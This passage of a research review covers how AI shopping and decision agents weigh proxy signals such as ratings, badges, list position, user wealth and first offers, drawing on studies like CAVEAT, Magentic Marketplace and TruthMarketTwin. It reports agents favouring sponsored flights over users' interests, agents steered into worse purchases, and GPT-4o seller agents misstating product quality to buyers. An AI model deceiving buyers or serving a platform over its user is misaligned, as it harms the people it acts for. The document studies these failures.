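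Wu and Xiao then subtract the reference policy's reliance from the model's and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference. They report excess reliance if the whole interval is above zero and a shortfall if it is all below zero. If the interval includes zero, they report "no resolved difference", which means that the test detected no error, though the model may still have relied on the fields too much or too little.

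#### Fields that predict nothing

In August 2026, researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.7-max and GPT-5.6 Terra. The first test used neutral biomarker names, no examples, and group-linked fields that added nothing to risk. All four models still showed a reliance of about 20 to 23 points on those fields. But the prompt included a statement that higher values mean greater severity, so the models may simply have followed it.

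The researchers therefore removed the statement and supplied the eighty examples. The learner's reliance was zero. Sonnet's was 21 points, DeepSeek's 24, Qwen's 25 and GPT's 29.

The models also adjusted too little when the fields became useful. Wu and Xiao increased the share of the variation in risk between patients that the fields explained from zero to about a third. The table shows reliance in percentage points for GPT-5.6 Terra, averaged over two later runs.

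| Fields' contribution to risk | Learner | GPT-5.6 Terra | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 21.2 | +21.2 |
| Low | 4.0 | 26.3 | +22.3 |
| Medium | 13.1 | 31.3 | +18.2 |
| High | 23.2 | 28.0 | +4.8 |

The learner's reliance rose by 23 points and GPT's by 7. The other three models adjusted even less, by an average of 0.05 points for each point of change in the learner's reliance. DeepSeek's reliance was 24 points when the fields were useless and 21 when the learner's reliance was 23. Measuring only the size of the effect would have given nearly the same result in both cases, although DeepSeek was wrong to rely on the useless fields and its reliance in the second case was about right.

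Part of the excess came from how the fields were labelled. The researchers divided each group-linked field into four bands and labelled the bands either "level 1" to "level 4" or with arbitrary two-letter codes. Both versions contained the same information, and neither helped to predict risk. Sonnet's reliance was 8.6 points with levels and −1.5 with codes. Qwen's was 26.8 and 10.1, and GPT's was 7.3 and 2.0. DeepSeek's reliance was also higher with levels, but the difference could have been due to chance. A star rating is also an ordered scale, so its format might increase its influence on shopping agents, though this experiment did not test that.

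#### Socially loaded names

Wu and Xiao also gave the group-linked values names such as "community health index" and "occupation exposure score". Without examples, this reduced all four models' reliance on useless fields, by 20.7 points in Sonnet, 15.2 in GPT, 9.1 in Qwen and 6.6 in DeepSeek.

The names also reduced Sonnet's reliance on the fields when they did predict risk, leaving it 9.6 to 12.1 points short of the true rule. The models may have learned to be cautious about information linked to social groups. They may also have taken the names literally, since a higher community health index suggests a lower need for care. The effect also depended on the prompt. With eighty examples, Sonnet's reliance on useless fields with social names rose from −1.0 to 18.6 points.

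#### Whether the models understood the evidence

With twelve fields, the learner ranked only 2% of pairs wrongly, so the examples contained enough information to rank the patients well. Sonnet ranked 29.8% wrongly. But in a six-field version with the scoring rule in the prompt, Sonnet made almost no errors and its reliance on the group-linked fields was exactly zero. Sonnet can evidently ignore a field it knows is useless, so its excess reliance in the main test may be a failure to learn from the examples rather than a decision to disregard evidence it understood.

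A test with real hospital records also suggests that Sonnet can misjudge the size of an effect. Sonnet had to choose which of two discharged diabetes patients to call first. Swapping a patient's insurer and admission source, which the outcome rule did not use, moved its choices by 0.2 points, but this swap rarely changed the type of insurer. In a further test, the researchers made insurance through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, predictive enough to justify a 10.4-point shift in its choices. Changing a patient's insurer from Blue Cross/Blue Shield to Medicaid moved them by 40.3 points.

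### The price of a sales phrase

In shopping tasks, researchers can rarely calculate how much a phrase such as "best-selling model" should count, but they can measure how much extra an agent would have the user pay for it. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) asked models to recommend one of two products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and specifications. They added one sentence, the cue, to one product's description. They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26% above the other's, until the model chose it only half the time.

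Suppose a model chooses the product with the cue 60% of the time when that product costs 12% more and 40% of the time when it costs 18% more. A straight line between these two points crosses 50% at a premium of 15%, which is the cue's price-equivalent. For each cue, the researchers ran 24 trials at each of eight prices for each of six pairs of headphones, or 1,152 trials in total. They balanced which product came first and which one had the cue.

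A 50% share can mean that the cue and the higher price cancel out, but a model that always picks the first product also ends up at 50%. Llama 3.1 8B picked the first product about 97% of the time, so Buecheler and colleagues excluded it from their comparisons.

The table converts some of the price-equivalents into dollars for a $130 pair of headphones. "Avoided" means the model chose the product less than half the time even when prices were equal.

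| Sentence added to one product | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." | $2 | $1 | $0 |
| "Our best-selling model, chosen by over 10,000 customers." | $17 | $2 | $17 |
| "Recommended by audio experts." | $26 | $2 | $18 |
| "9 out of 10 buyers keep it." (the other product: "1 out of 10 buyers returns it.") | $29 | $10 | $0 |
| "Only a few left in stock." | $2 | Avoided | $0 |
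| A note about a printed serial number | $3 | Avoided | $0 |

Counting choices at equal prices would have hidden these differences. GPT-4o chose the best-seller in 100% of trials and the product with the serial number in 99%, but it gave up the product with the serial number for a much smaller saving. Counting can also rank signals in the wrong order. GPT-4o chose the product with few left in stock 95% of the time and the one that nine in ten buyers keep 72% of the time, yet the claim about buyers keeping the product was worth about fourteen times as much.

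#### Which premiums are too high

Buecheler and colleagues point out that a price-equivalent does not by itself show an irrational bias. Ten thousand customers might be a good reason to pay $17 more, and the experiment did not measure quality, so it could not show otherwise.

For a few cues, the right premium is clear. The two sentences in the table describe the same return rate, since if nine out of ten buyers keep a product, one out of ten returns it. The more positive wording should therefore add nothing to the price, but GPT-4o accepted a price up to $29 higher for it. It handled other changes of wording correctly, giving no premium to "25% of shoppers" over "1 in 4 shoppers" or to a rating out of 5 over the same rating out of 10. Its premium for an expert recommendation also depended on whether the expertise was relevant. For a coffee machine, a recommendation from coffee experts was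 worth 21.6% of the price, and one from audio experts was worth 1.9%.

Being listed first should also be worth nothing, because the researchers balanced the order. When two products were identical, GPT-4o treated first place as worth 1.0% of the price, and the smaller GPT-4o mini treated it as worth 14.0%.

#### Comparing models

A high price-equivalent can mean that the cue is persuasive or that the language model is barely sensitive to price. In a simple version of the choice model, the chance of choosing the product depends on δ − λg, where δ is the effect of the cue, λ is the language model's sensitivity to price and g is the price premium. The price-equivalent is the premium at which this chance is 50%, which is δ/λ. Halving λ therefore doubles the price-equivalent even if δ stays the same.

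To test each model's sensitivity to price, the researchers offered it two identical products with no cue, one of them 10% more expensive. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the more expensive one in 1% of trials, while Amazon's Nova Micro picked it in 44%. Nova Micro also kept choosing the best-seller when it cost more than twice as much as its rival, probably more because the model is insensitive to price than because the best-seller claim is strong.

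The dollar amounts are approximate. Rewording the question changed the values of the strongest cues by up to about 8 percentage points. GPT-4o's price-equivalent for the claim about 10,000 customers ranged from 10% for one pair of products to more than 26% for another.

### The cheapest flight for rich and poor users

Sometimes the user's request determines how much a signal should count. When a user asks for the cheapest flight, their wealth should make no difference, because the cheapest flight is the same for rich and poor users. *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether wealth made a difference anyway. The researchers, from Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, ran 325,000 experiments on 13 models.

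The researchers invented 32 users who differed in finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Half were wealthy and half were struggling financially, and the other four attributes were balanced between the two groups. Depending on the condition, the agent could look up the user's profile or read their emails. It then searched a fixed list of 200 flights from Denver to Chicago, priced from $91 to $883, and recommended five. The researchers compared the average price of the five recommendations for wealthy and poor users who had made the same request. Other tasks involved health insurance and doctoral programmes.

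When asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor ones, a gap of $208. The gap was $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8. The agents rarely mentioned that they had weighed price against anything else.

Averaged over all types of request, Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap, at $198, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at $177. Most of Claude's gap therefore came from requests that left it more room to consider the user's circumstances. The averages combine requests for the cheapest flight, a comfortable flight, a flight under $200 and simply "a flight", so they are a poor measure of how often agents fail to follow instructions.

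Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that some models interpret "cheapest" relative to what they think the user can comfortably afford. A $200 limit left little room for that interpretation and brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of that reduction is automatic, because an agent that obeys the limit can choose only flights between $91 and $200.

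#### Where the agents got their information

Blocking the financial part of the profile reduced the gap in flight prices to between −$11 and $17 across the 13 models, so financial information must have caused most of the gap. Blocking employment information left most gaps in place and increased some. GPT-5.5's gap in monthly insurance premiums, for example, rose from $122 to $171.

The agents could also infer wealth from emails, such as a message about a tax return. When Claude Opus 4.8 could read only two of the ten emails, the gap in flight prices was $248, compared with $59 when it could read all ten. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the same pattern. When limited to two emails, it opened both financial emails first in 97% of trials, so it saw little else about the user. But reading about a user's finances did not always affect the recommendations. GPT-5-nano looked up financial information in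 87% of trials, and its gap was only $13.

These results show that wealth changed recommendations, including some that should have been the same for everyone, but not that the agents found the cheapest flight and rejected it. The search tool returned ten flights at a time, so an agent that began by looking for comfortable flights might never have seen the cheapest. An average over five recommendations also cannot show whether the cheapest flight was among them.

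#### Wealth and sponsored flights

In another experiment, a user's apparent wealth affected how agents balanced the user's interests against a company's. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, told models that a booking site would like them to favour its sponsors, then asked them to recommend either a sponsored flight or a cheaper one. The 23 models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time when details in the request suggested that the user had high status, and 48.6% of the time when the details suggested low status.

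The researchers model the user's benefit from a flight as V − c/w, where V is the flight's value, c its cost and w the user's wealth. If a sponsored flight costs $300 more and is otherwise equal, it reduces the benefit by 0.75 for a user with $400 and by 0.0015 for one with $200,000. The loss is much smaller for the richer user, but an agent that served only the user would still recommend the cheaper flight to both.

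*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeats part of this work with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Increasing the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the model's recommendation rate for the sponsored flight by at most 7 percentage points, while increasing the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by 78 to 80 points.

### When the user has stated no preference

The patient task, the paired sentences and the request for the cheapest flight all provide a standard for how much a signal should matter, which ACES and ABxLab lacked. A request such as "find me a flight" provides no such standard, because a wealthy user may welcome a more comfortable seat and a poor user a lower price. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that their results for such requests do not show whether the agents helped or harmed the users.

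Models also differ in what they choose when the request leaves the decision to them. *PriceBench* (2026) measures the preferences of 28 models when they book hotels. In one example on the project's website, *A behavioral benchmark for LLM booking agents*, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose a cheaper three-star hotel, while Gemma3 4B and Phi-4 Mini chose a more expensive four-star one. The website describes neither choice as wrong. More capable models made more consistent choices, but capability did not predict their preferences, so better models may continue to disagree about which hotel to book.

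Giving the agent more information about the user does not always solve the problem. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports that the amount a model would pay for travel features changed with how the researchers described the user, whether through a persona, examples of earlier choices or both. Hints that the user might like more expensive options could push the amount to extremes.

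Some mistakes can still be identified when the user hasn't stated a preference. An agent should not change its choice of hotel because the researchers swapped the order of the options, or reject a hotel that is cheaper and at least as good in every other respect. But whether a fourth star is worth the extra money depends on what the user wants, and Priyanshu and colleagues could not ask because their users were invented.

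## Simulated markets where the seller or platform controls the signals

In the experiments described so far, researchers set the ratings, badges and positions at random or by a known rule. In a real marketplace, sellers and platform operators control these signals, and they earn more from some purchases than from others. Simulated markets let researchers reproduce this conflict of interest and check whether agents still buy what the user asked for.

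### How manipulation weakens a signal

When buyers rely on a rating, sellers gain by raising the rating, whether or not they improve the product. This is adversarial Goodhart. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, model how much information a signal loses in this way. Applied to a shop, their model gives each product a rating of

x = η + mβγ,

where η is the rating the product would get without manipulation (here, its true quality), γ is the seller's skill at manipulation, m is how easy ratings are to manipulate, and β is the weight that buyers put on ratings. Manipulation grows with β because a high rating is worth more to a seller when buyers rely on it more. Since sellers differ in skill, a buyer can't tell whether a high rating reflects a good product or a good manipulator.

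Suppose m is 1, and η and γ are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If buyers estimate quality as βx, their average squared error is (1 − β)² + β⁴. The first term is the error from discounting real quality, and the second is the error from being misled by manipulation.

| Weight on the rating (β) | Share of variation in ratings due to quality | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
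| 0.59 | 74% | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |

If buyers ignore ratings, nobody manipulates them, and each rating equals the product's quality. Buyers who study these ratings will conclude that they should give them a weight of 1. But once all buyers use that weight, manipulation causes half of the variation in ratings, and the buyers' estimates are no better than if they had ignored ratings. If buyers keep re-estimating the weight from new data, they settle at 0.68. Frankel and Kartik prove that buyers would do better to commit to a lower weight (0.59 in this example), because sellers would then manipulate less.

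A single buyer cannot bring this about. If all the other buyers give ratings a weight of 0.59, ratings become accurate enough to justify a weight of 0.74, so each buyer gains by relying on them more. A company whose agents made a large share of a shop's purchases might be able to keep the weight low.

Platform operators can influence agents without manipulating ratings, because they choose the ranking, the endorsement badges and the products that appear side by side. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) describes this control and argues that the incentives of platforms and sellers can converge in ways that harm buyers, even without any agreement between them. With some agents, an operator could determine almost every choice by deciding which product to list first. Five of the 28 models in *PriceBench*, all small ones such as Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B, picked the first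 hotel listed in 88 to 100% of tasks, whatever its features.

### CAVEAT: nine marketplaces with one best product per task

CAVEAT, released in September 2026, tests what happens when a marketplace favours products that are not the best for the user. Li and colleagues built nine working websites modelled on real platforms for short-term lodging, general retail, food delivery, groceries, second-hand goods, sneakers, freelance services, handmade goods and sports equipment. An agent receives a request, searches the site, compares products and places an order. It can filter and sort the results as it likes.

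Each request contains hard requirements, such as a price under $1,000, and usually comparative preferences, such as the lightest laptop with the longest battery life. The researchers built each catalogue so that exactly one product meets every requirement and is the best on every preference. The correct choice therefore doesn't depend on how important battery life is relative to weight. The catalogues also contain near misses, so an agent that sorts by one feature and takes the top result will buy the wrong product. A researcher completed every task by hand to confirm that the displayed information was sufficient.

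The researchers ran each task in two versions of the marketplace. One used eight steering mechanisms, which are ways of presenting products that favour what the platform wants to sell. The other was a control with the same request, products, facts and prices but no steering. In the main set of tasks, the mechanisms favoured six products that the researchers chose at random from all but the best one.

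None of the mechanisms involves a false statement, so an agent doesn't have to detect lies to choose correctly. Discounts refer to real catalogue prices, low-stock messages match the actual stock, and the agent can find the full price before it buys.

The optimal purchase rate is the share of episodes in which the agent buys the best product. The drop caused by steering is

Δ = R(control) − R(steered),

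where R is the optimal purchase rate in each version. A large drop means that the agent can solve the task but fails when the marketplace presents the same products differently.

#### Results with and without steering

Li and colleagues ran five models three times on each of 52 tasks, with about 70 products per task. The models bought the best product in 78.6% of control episodes and 17.3% of steered episodes, a drop of 61.3 percentage points. GPT-5.6-Sol with low reasoning effort had the smallest drop, 37.2 points (from 91.0% to 53.8%), and the largest drop was 78.9 points.

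Most of the lost purchases went to the six products that the marketplace favoured. Agents bought one of these in 1.3% of control episodes and 62.8% of steered ones. Grok-4.3 did so in 91.7% of steered episodes. If steering had merely confused the agents, their mistakes would have been spread more evenly over the catalogue.

The products they bought were also poor substitutes. The researchers scored each episode from 0 to 1, with 0 for breaking a hard requirement or placing no order. For each preference, they divided the product's improvement by the best possible improvement and squared the result. A laptop halfway between the user's weight limit and the lightest suitable model would score 0.25 for weight. Episodes that missed the best product averaged about 0.11 with steering and 0.23 without it.

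Larger models and more reasoning reduced the damage in CAVEAT, but this may not hold for every kind of manipulation. According to *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026), larger models were more susceptible in DECEPTICON, an earlier benchmark of manipulative page designs.

#### Each mechanism alone

The researchers also switched on one mechanism at a time in the general retail shop, running 60 episodes per mechanism with GPT-5.6-Sol at low reasoning effort. Without steering, the model bought the best product every time.

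| Mechanism | What the marketplace does | Optimal purchase rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsored placement | Puts favoured products in labelled slots near the top | 63.3% |
| Preferential ranking | Lists favoured products first and pushes others down | 75.0% |
| Drip pricing | Shows a base price in the results and the price of the required version only on the product page | 83.3% |
| Defaults and bundling | Preselects extras, bundles or upgrades | 90.0% |
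| Promotional framing | Adds discount badges, reference prices and highlighted features | 93.3% |
| Friction and obstruction | Adds steps to reach other products or undo a default | 95.0% |
| Trust signals | Adds badges and shows existing ratings more prominently | 96.7% |
| Scarcity and social proof | Adds low-stock and popularity messages | 98.3% |
| All eight together | | 51.7% |

The drops caused by the eight mechanisms individually add up to 105 points, but all eight together caused a drop of only 48.3. Several mechanisms must therefore mislead the agent in the same episodes. Sponsored placement alone caused a drop of 36.7 points, so the main result does not depend on an unusual combination of pressures.

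Badges, prominent ratings and popularity messages had very little effect by themselves. The four smallest drops each come from four or fewer failed episodes out of 60, so they could be due to chance. In ACES, agents relied on badges mainly when the user had given no criterion, whereas CAVEAT's users state what they want. An agent with clear criteria seems to have little use for a badge, but it still has to decide which products to look at, and position affects that decision.

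#### A catalogue of 2,112 products

A harder version of the test has five tasks, each with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. In the default order, the best product is never on the first page, so the agent must browse further or use the filters. In the steered version, favoured products fill the first page.

Li and colleagues ran GPT-5.6-Sol with high reasoning effort ten times on each task. It bought the best product in 90.0% of control episodes and in none of the 50 steered ones. In every steered episode, it stopped on page 1 and bought a worse product that met the hard requirements. The size of the catalogue can't explain this result, since the agent usually found the best product in the control episodes.

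### Why agents in CAVEAT chose badly

Li and colleagues read 200 trajectories and noted three recurring mistakes. Agents stopped searching too early, added priorities the user had not stated, and chose a product before checking important facts. The researchers designed a separate test for each mistake.

#### Stopping the search too early

The sponsored-slot experiment described earlier tested for early stopping. Among episodes in which the agent visited the inferior product, the share in which the agent bought it rose from zero to 80% when the product moved near the top of the results.

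The agent may have treated the prominent position as a sign of quality, or it may buy the first acceptable product it examines. In the second case, the sponsored slot worked by leading the agent to examine the inferior product first, and the agent might never have opened the best product's page. Researchers could separate these explanations by having the agent read both product pages before it sees the results page, then varying only the slot.

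#### Adding a priority the user did not state

In the second test, the researchers swapped the order of two preferences in the request, for example asking for long battery life and low weight instead of low weight and long battery life. They ran GPT-5.6-Sol with high reasoning effort on the five large catalogues, 50 times with each order. The model never found the best product and never went beyond the third page of results.

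Among the products it inspected, the agent usually bought the one that was best on whichever preference came first. It did so in 45 of 50 episodes when preference A came first and in 41 of 50 when B did. In its written reasoning, it said that the user cared more about the first preference.

The agents in this test had read the facts about the products they compared, so the wording affected the final choice itself. It is less clear that they chose wrongly, since people often mention the most important thing first, and an agent choosing between a light laptop and a long-lasting one needs some way to break the tie. The larger mistake was accepting that trade-off when another product was best on both. The word order came from the user, so the test does not show that a marketplace could change an agent's priorities in the same way.

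#### Settling on a misread fact

Sometimes the agent found the best product but rejected it because of a factual mistake, most often about the price. The 23 episodes mentioned earlier came from 19 combinations of model, task and marketplace version. In 13 of these, the same model handled the fact correctly on another attempt and succeeded, so the mistakes were often lapses rather than a lasting inability to understand the page.

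To test whether a marketplace could cause such mistakes, the researchers switched on drip pricing alone. Suppose a user needs a laptop with 32 GB of memory. The results page shows one laptop at $899, but that price is for 16 GB, and only the product page gives the 32 GB price of $1,149. An agent that compares prices on the results page will use a price that is $250 too low for this laptop. GPT-5.6-Terra with low reasoning effort bought the wrong product in 35 of 60 episodes, and each time it was the drip-priced one.

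The price on the results page is a proxy for the price the user will pay, so this is the closest CAVEAT comes to the pattern in the dehumidifier example. But the total of 35 can include agents that never opened the product page, agents that opened it and missed the higher price, and agents that saw the higher price and ignored it. Only the last group would have chosen against evidence they had.

#### How much of the failure happens during the search

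Most of the evidence from CAVEAT suggests that agents fail during the search, before the final choice. In the large catalogues, all 50 failed agents had a retrieval gap, because they stopped before they reached the best product and never saw the decisive evidence. The two mechanisms with the largest effects, sponsored placement and preferential ranking, also change which products an agent sees first. The 23 episodes with misread facts are failures at the final choice, but they are few compared with the hundreds of steered episodes that ended in the wrong purchase.

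A proxy may still have caused the search failures. An agent that stops on page 1 relies on position to decide when it has seen enough, as if the products listed first were the best available. For a user, the result is the same as if the agent had read about the best product and ignored it, but looking at more products would help only the agent that stops too early.

### Magentic Marketplace: taking the first offer

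In *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), the agent deals with other agents that represent the sellers, rather than with a website as in CAVEAT. A customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives offers and pays for one. The businesses are invented Mexican restaurants and building contractors. The larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 businesses.

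Each customer wants certain items and amenities, such as a plate of flautas and outdoor seating. The customer's benefit is

U = V × F − P,

where V is the value of a suitable order, F is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise, and P is the price. The researchers set V at twice the average price of the items. If flautas usually cost $11, an order at $10 from a restaurant with outdoor seating gives a benefit of $12. The same order from a restaurant without outdoor seating gives a loss of $10.

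The models strongly preferred the first offer they received, accepting it in 60 to 100% of cases and rarely accepting the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 hired contractors, where it accepted the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. Bansal and colleagues estimate that responding first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage.

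The order of businesses in the search results mattered much less than the order in which offers arrived. When three identical businesses appeared in different positions, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. The agents saw the whole list of businesses at once, but offers arrived one at a time, and an agent could pay for the first before seeing the others. Agents that pay immediately never compare offers, so favoring the first offer is also mostly a failure to gather evidence.

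Taking the first offer harms the customer only if a later offer would have been better, but a business can speed up its replies without improving its food. One result suggests that the habit can hurt customers. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 at minimal reasoning and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. They suspect that longer lists lead agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose offers may arrive first. They did not test this explanation, and an overloaded context could also explain the drop.

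Agents made much better final choices when the search was done for them. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible benefit when they were given only the three businesses that best matched each request.

The researchers also let businesses put false claims in their descriptions, such as a Michelin listing or 50,000 satisfied customers. GPT-4o and two smaller models sent more payments to businesses that made such claims, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also among the most likely to take the first offer, so a model's resistance to one kind of signal is evidently a poor guide to its resistance to another.

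A later paper, *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), describes a similar mistake by an untrained selling agent. In one transcript, three buyers opened with bids between $9.00 and $10.50. The agent pursued the buyer who had bid $10.50, whose budget was $25.40, and never approached another who could have paid $40.11. The researchers had forced the opening bids close together, so the small differences between them revealed almost nothing about the buyers' budgets.

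### TruthMarketTwin: sellers who misstate quality

CAVEAT's marketplaces contain no false claims, and researchers wrote the false claims in Magentic Marketplace. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents acting as sellers would misstate quality themselves. In its simulated market, TruthMarketTwin, ten sellers and ten buyers, all run by GPT-4o, trade for ten rounds.

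A high-quality product costs the seller $4 to make, and a low-quality one costs $2. The market fixes the price at $8 for a product advertised as high quality and $3 for one advertised as low quality. The seller therefore earns $4 from an honest high-quality sale and $6 from selling a low-quality product as high quality. Buyers value a high-quality product at $12 and a low-quality one at $4, so they gain $4 from the honest sale and lose $4 from the deceptive one. They see the advertised quality and the seller's past ratings, but learn the true quality only after paying.

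When ratings were the only safeguard, an average of 45.8 out of 357.0 sales per run were deceptive, or about 13%. In a second version, sellers could back a claim with a warrant, which was an $8 deposit. A buyer could pay $1 to challenge the claim, and the seller lost the deposit if the claim proved false. A successful challenge therefore turned the seller's $6 profit from deception into a $2 loss. Deceptive sales fell to 14.0 out of 461.6, or about 3%.

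A warrant is a more reliable signal than a rating because it costs an honest seller nothing, while a dishonest seller risks losing the deposit. Frankel and Kartik note that manipulated signals can still be informative when those with more to offer can send a strong signal more easily. In TruthMarketTwin, a seller who backs false claims with a warrant earns less than one who honestly produces high-quality goods if buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims.

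Lei and colleagues describe the deception as autonomous. They did not tell the sellers to deceive, but their instructions stated that sellers could advertise any quality and gave the profit from selling a low-quality product as high quality. The buyers had enough money to buy everything on offer and did so in every run, so no seller lost a sale because of a bad rating. A seller interested only in profit would have deceived every time, so the sellers were surprisingly honest given their incentives.

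Because every product sold, the experiment can't show whether buyers trusted ratings too much, but it allows a rough check on their trust in advertised quality. About 82.5% of the products advertised as high quality were high quality, so buying one gained the buyer $2.60 on average (0.825 × $4 − 0.175 × $4). Trusting the sellers' claims was therefore sensible on average, even though some sellers were lying.

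Deception also varied with the setup. In further runs with ratings alone, sellers could message one another and received news of financial pressure, such as higher platform fees. Deceptive sales fell to between 7.4 and 9.8 per run, although the researchers had designed the news to make deception more tempting. The study used a single model and five runs per condition, so the results are weak evidence of how often selling agents would deceive elsewhere.

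### How far the results apply to real markets

These simulations cannot show how often agents make bad purchases in real shops. Li and colleagues describe CAVEAT as a stress test, and its marketplaces never promote the best product. In a real shop, sellers of good products also advertise, and a ranking based on past sales may reflect quality, so an agent that trusts the first page would do better than it did in CAVEAT. But CAVEAT also leaves out fake reviews and false discounts, which some real sellers use and which could make the agent do worse.

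CAVEAT's requests are also unusually precise. Shoppers rarely state every criterion that matters to them, and few catalogues contain a product that is best on all of them. With a vaguer request, badges and ratings might matter more than they did in the tests of single mechanisms. The products have invented names, so agents cannot use their knowledge of real brands. That knowledge could help them or add another bias.

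None of the three markets reproduces the full cycle in Frankel and Kartik's model, in which buyers rely on a signal, sellers respond and the signal gets worse. CAVEAT's steering mechanisms stay the same whatever agents do, and the participants in Magentic Marketplace do not learn from earlier trades. Sellers in TruthMarketTwin remember earlier rounds, but they have no reason to protect or inflate their ratings when everything sells. The title rewrites in ACES come closer but covered only one round of changes.

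Small experiments can use real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents traded employees' belongings in the company's Slack workspace without prior human approval of the deals. The company ran four versions of the market at once and exchanged the goods according to only one. The trial had real consequences, but it had no platform operator that profited by promoting one item over another.

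## Tests that separate finding evidence from using it

In CAVEAT's largest catalogues, agents failed because they stopped searching before reaching the best product. An agent that never opens an inspection report has not ignored it, so researchers need to know where a failure began before they can blame a proxy for the final choice. Several groups have traced failures in web search, shopping, customer service and simulated laboratories, but they disagree about whether agents more often fail to find the evidence or to use it.

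### How researchers sort failed searches

To tell whether an agent failed to find the evidence or failed to use it, researchers must know in advance which documents contain the answer. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, released in August 2026, uses a benchmark of 830 hard questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators labelled the documents for each question. On average, six documents per question are relevant, and about three of those are gold documents, whose content is enough to derive the answer.

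Each query returns five documents with an excerpt from each, and the agent can open any of them in full. When the agent finishes, the researchers check its answer and look for gold documents among all its search results. A wrong answer counts as a retrieval gap if the results include no gold document, and as a utilization gap if they include at least one. Runs that end without an answer count as wrong. The researchers then divide each gap in two.

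| What appeared in the search results | Type of gap | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| No relevant document | Retrieval | The agent searched in the wrong direction |
| Relevant documents, but no gold document | Retrieval | The agent came close and missed the last step |
| Some of the gold documents | Utilization | The agent may still have lacked part of the evidence |
| All the gold documents | Utilization | The agent had the evidence and answered wrongly |

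The rule counts an agent as having evidence as soon as a gold document appears in the results, even if the agent never opens it and the excerpt leaves out the important sentence.

### Web-search agents usually miss the document

The researchers ran six agents on all 830 questions, for a total of 4,980 runs. Accuracy ranged from 38.0% for gpt-oss-120b to 74.1% for GLM 5.1. Retrieval gaps made up 51.6% to 64.1% of the errors for five of the agents and 48.0% for the sixth, Kimi K2.6.

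Those majorities are fairly small, and they depend partly on how the researchers treat unfinished runs. Tongyi DeepResearch ended 38.0% of its runs without an answer, mostly because old search results had filled its context window (the amount of text a model can process at once). If only runs with an answer are counted, retrieval gaps drop from 56.9% of its errors to 39.0%. For Kimi K2.6, they drop to 24.4%. When these two agents gave a wrong answer, they had usually retrieved a gold document.

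Comparing agents on the same question gives stronger evidence that search matters. On the 366 questions where some agents retrieved a gold document and others did not, agents answered correctly 73.8% of the time when they retrieved one and 2.2% of the time when they did not. All six agents used the same search engine, so the difference in what they found came from their queries.

The failed runs were also 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as the successful ones. Unlike the agents in CAVEAT, which stopped too early, these agents kept searching in the wrong places. In most retrieval gaps (55 to 67%, depending on the agent), no relevant document ever appeared.

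The utilization gaps are harder to interpret. Kimi K2.6 had retrieved every gold document in 71.4% of its utilization gaps, so it probably had the evidence it needed in those cases. In 43.2% of its gaps, gpt-oss-120b had retrieved only some of the gold documents, and further searching might have helped. About a fifth of Kimi K2.6's wrong answers were nearly correct, differing from the correct text mainly in punctuation, formatting or added explanation.

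To estimate how much agents could gain from better evidence, the researchers gave the relevant documents directly to GPT-4o. It answered 87.5% of the questions correctly, while the six agents averaged 59.5%. Better search would not necessarily close the whole gap, because GPT-4o may also read the documents better than some of the agents.

The researchers repeated the experiment on the open web with four agents and 200 questions. Nobody had labelled the web's documents, so a language model judged whether each agent had gathered enough evidence. Retrieval gaps accounted for 68 to 88% of errors. Neither experiment tested whether a proxy led agents to their wrong answers.

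### When agents don't ask for the facts they need

Shopping agents may also skip information that they are able to get. Market Business News reports on Tool-Lab, a simulated shop in which Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested eight models. An agent choosing between coffees had to request each piece of information separately, including price and package weight. Wadi and Ma varied whether each request was free or cost a simulated $10, and whether the user asked for the lowest price per weight or gave a vaguer goal.

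With the vague goal, agents chose the coffee with the lowest unit price in 89% of sessions when requests were free and in 29% when they cost $10. With the specific goal, the charge reduced the share only from 94% to 83%.

When the goal was vague and requests were expensive, agents often chose without asking for the weight or the cents part of the price. An agent that knows only the dollar price can't calculate a unit price, so it may use the dollar price as a proxy. This agent fails the first of the three conditions because it never had the decisive evidence.

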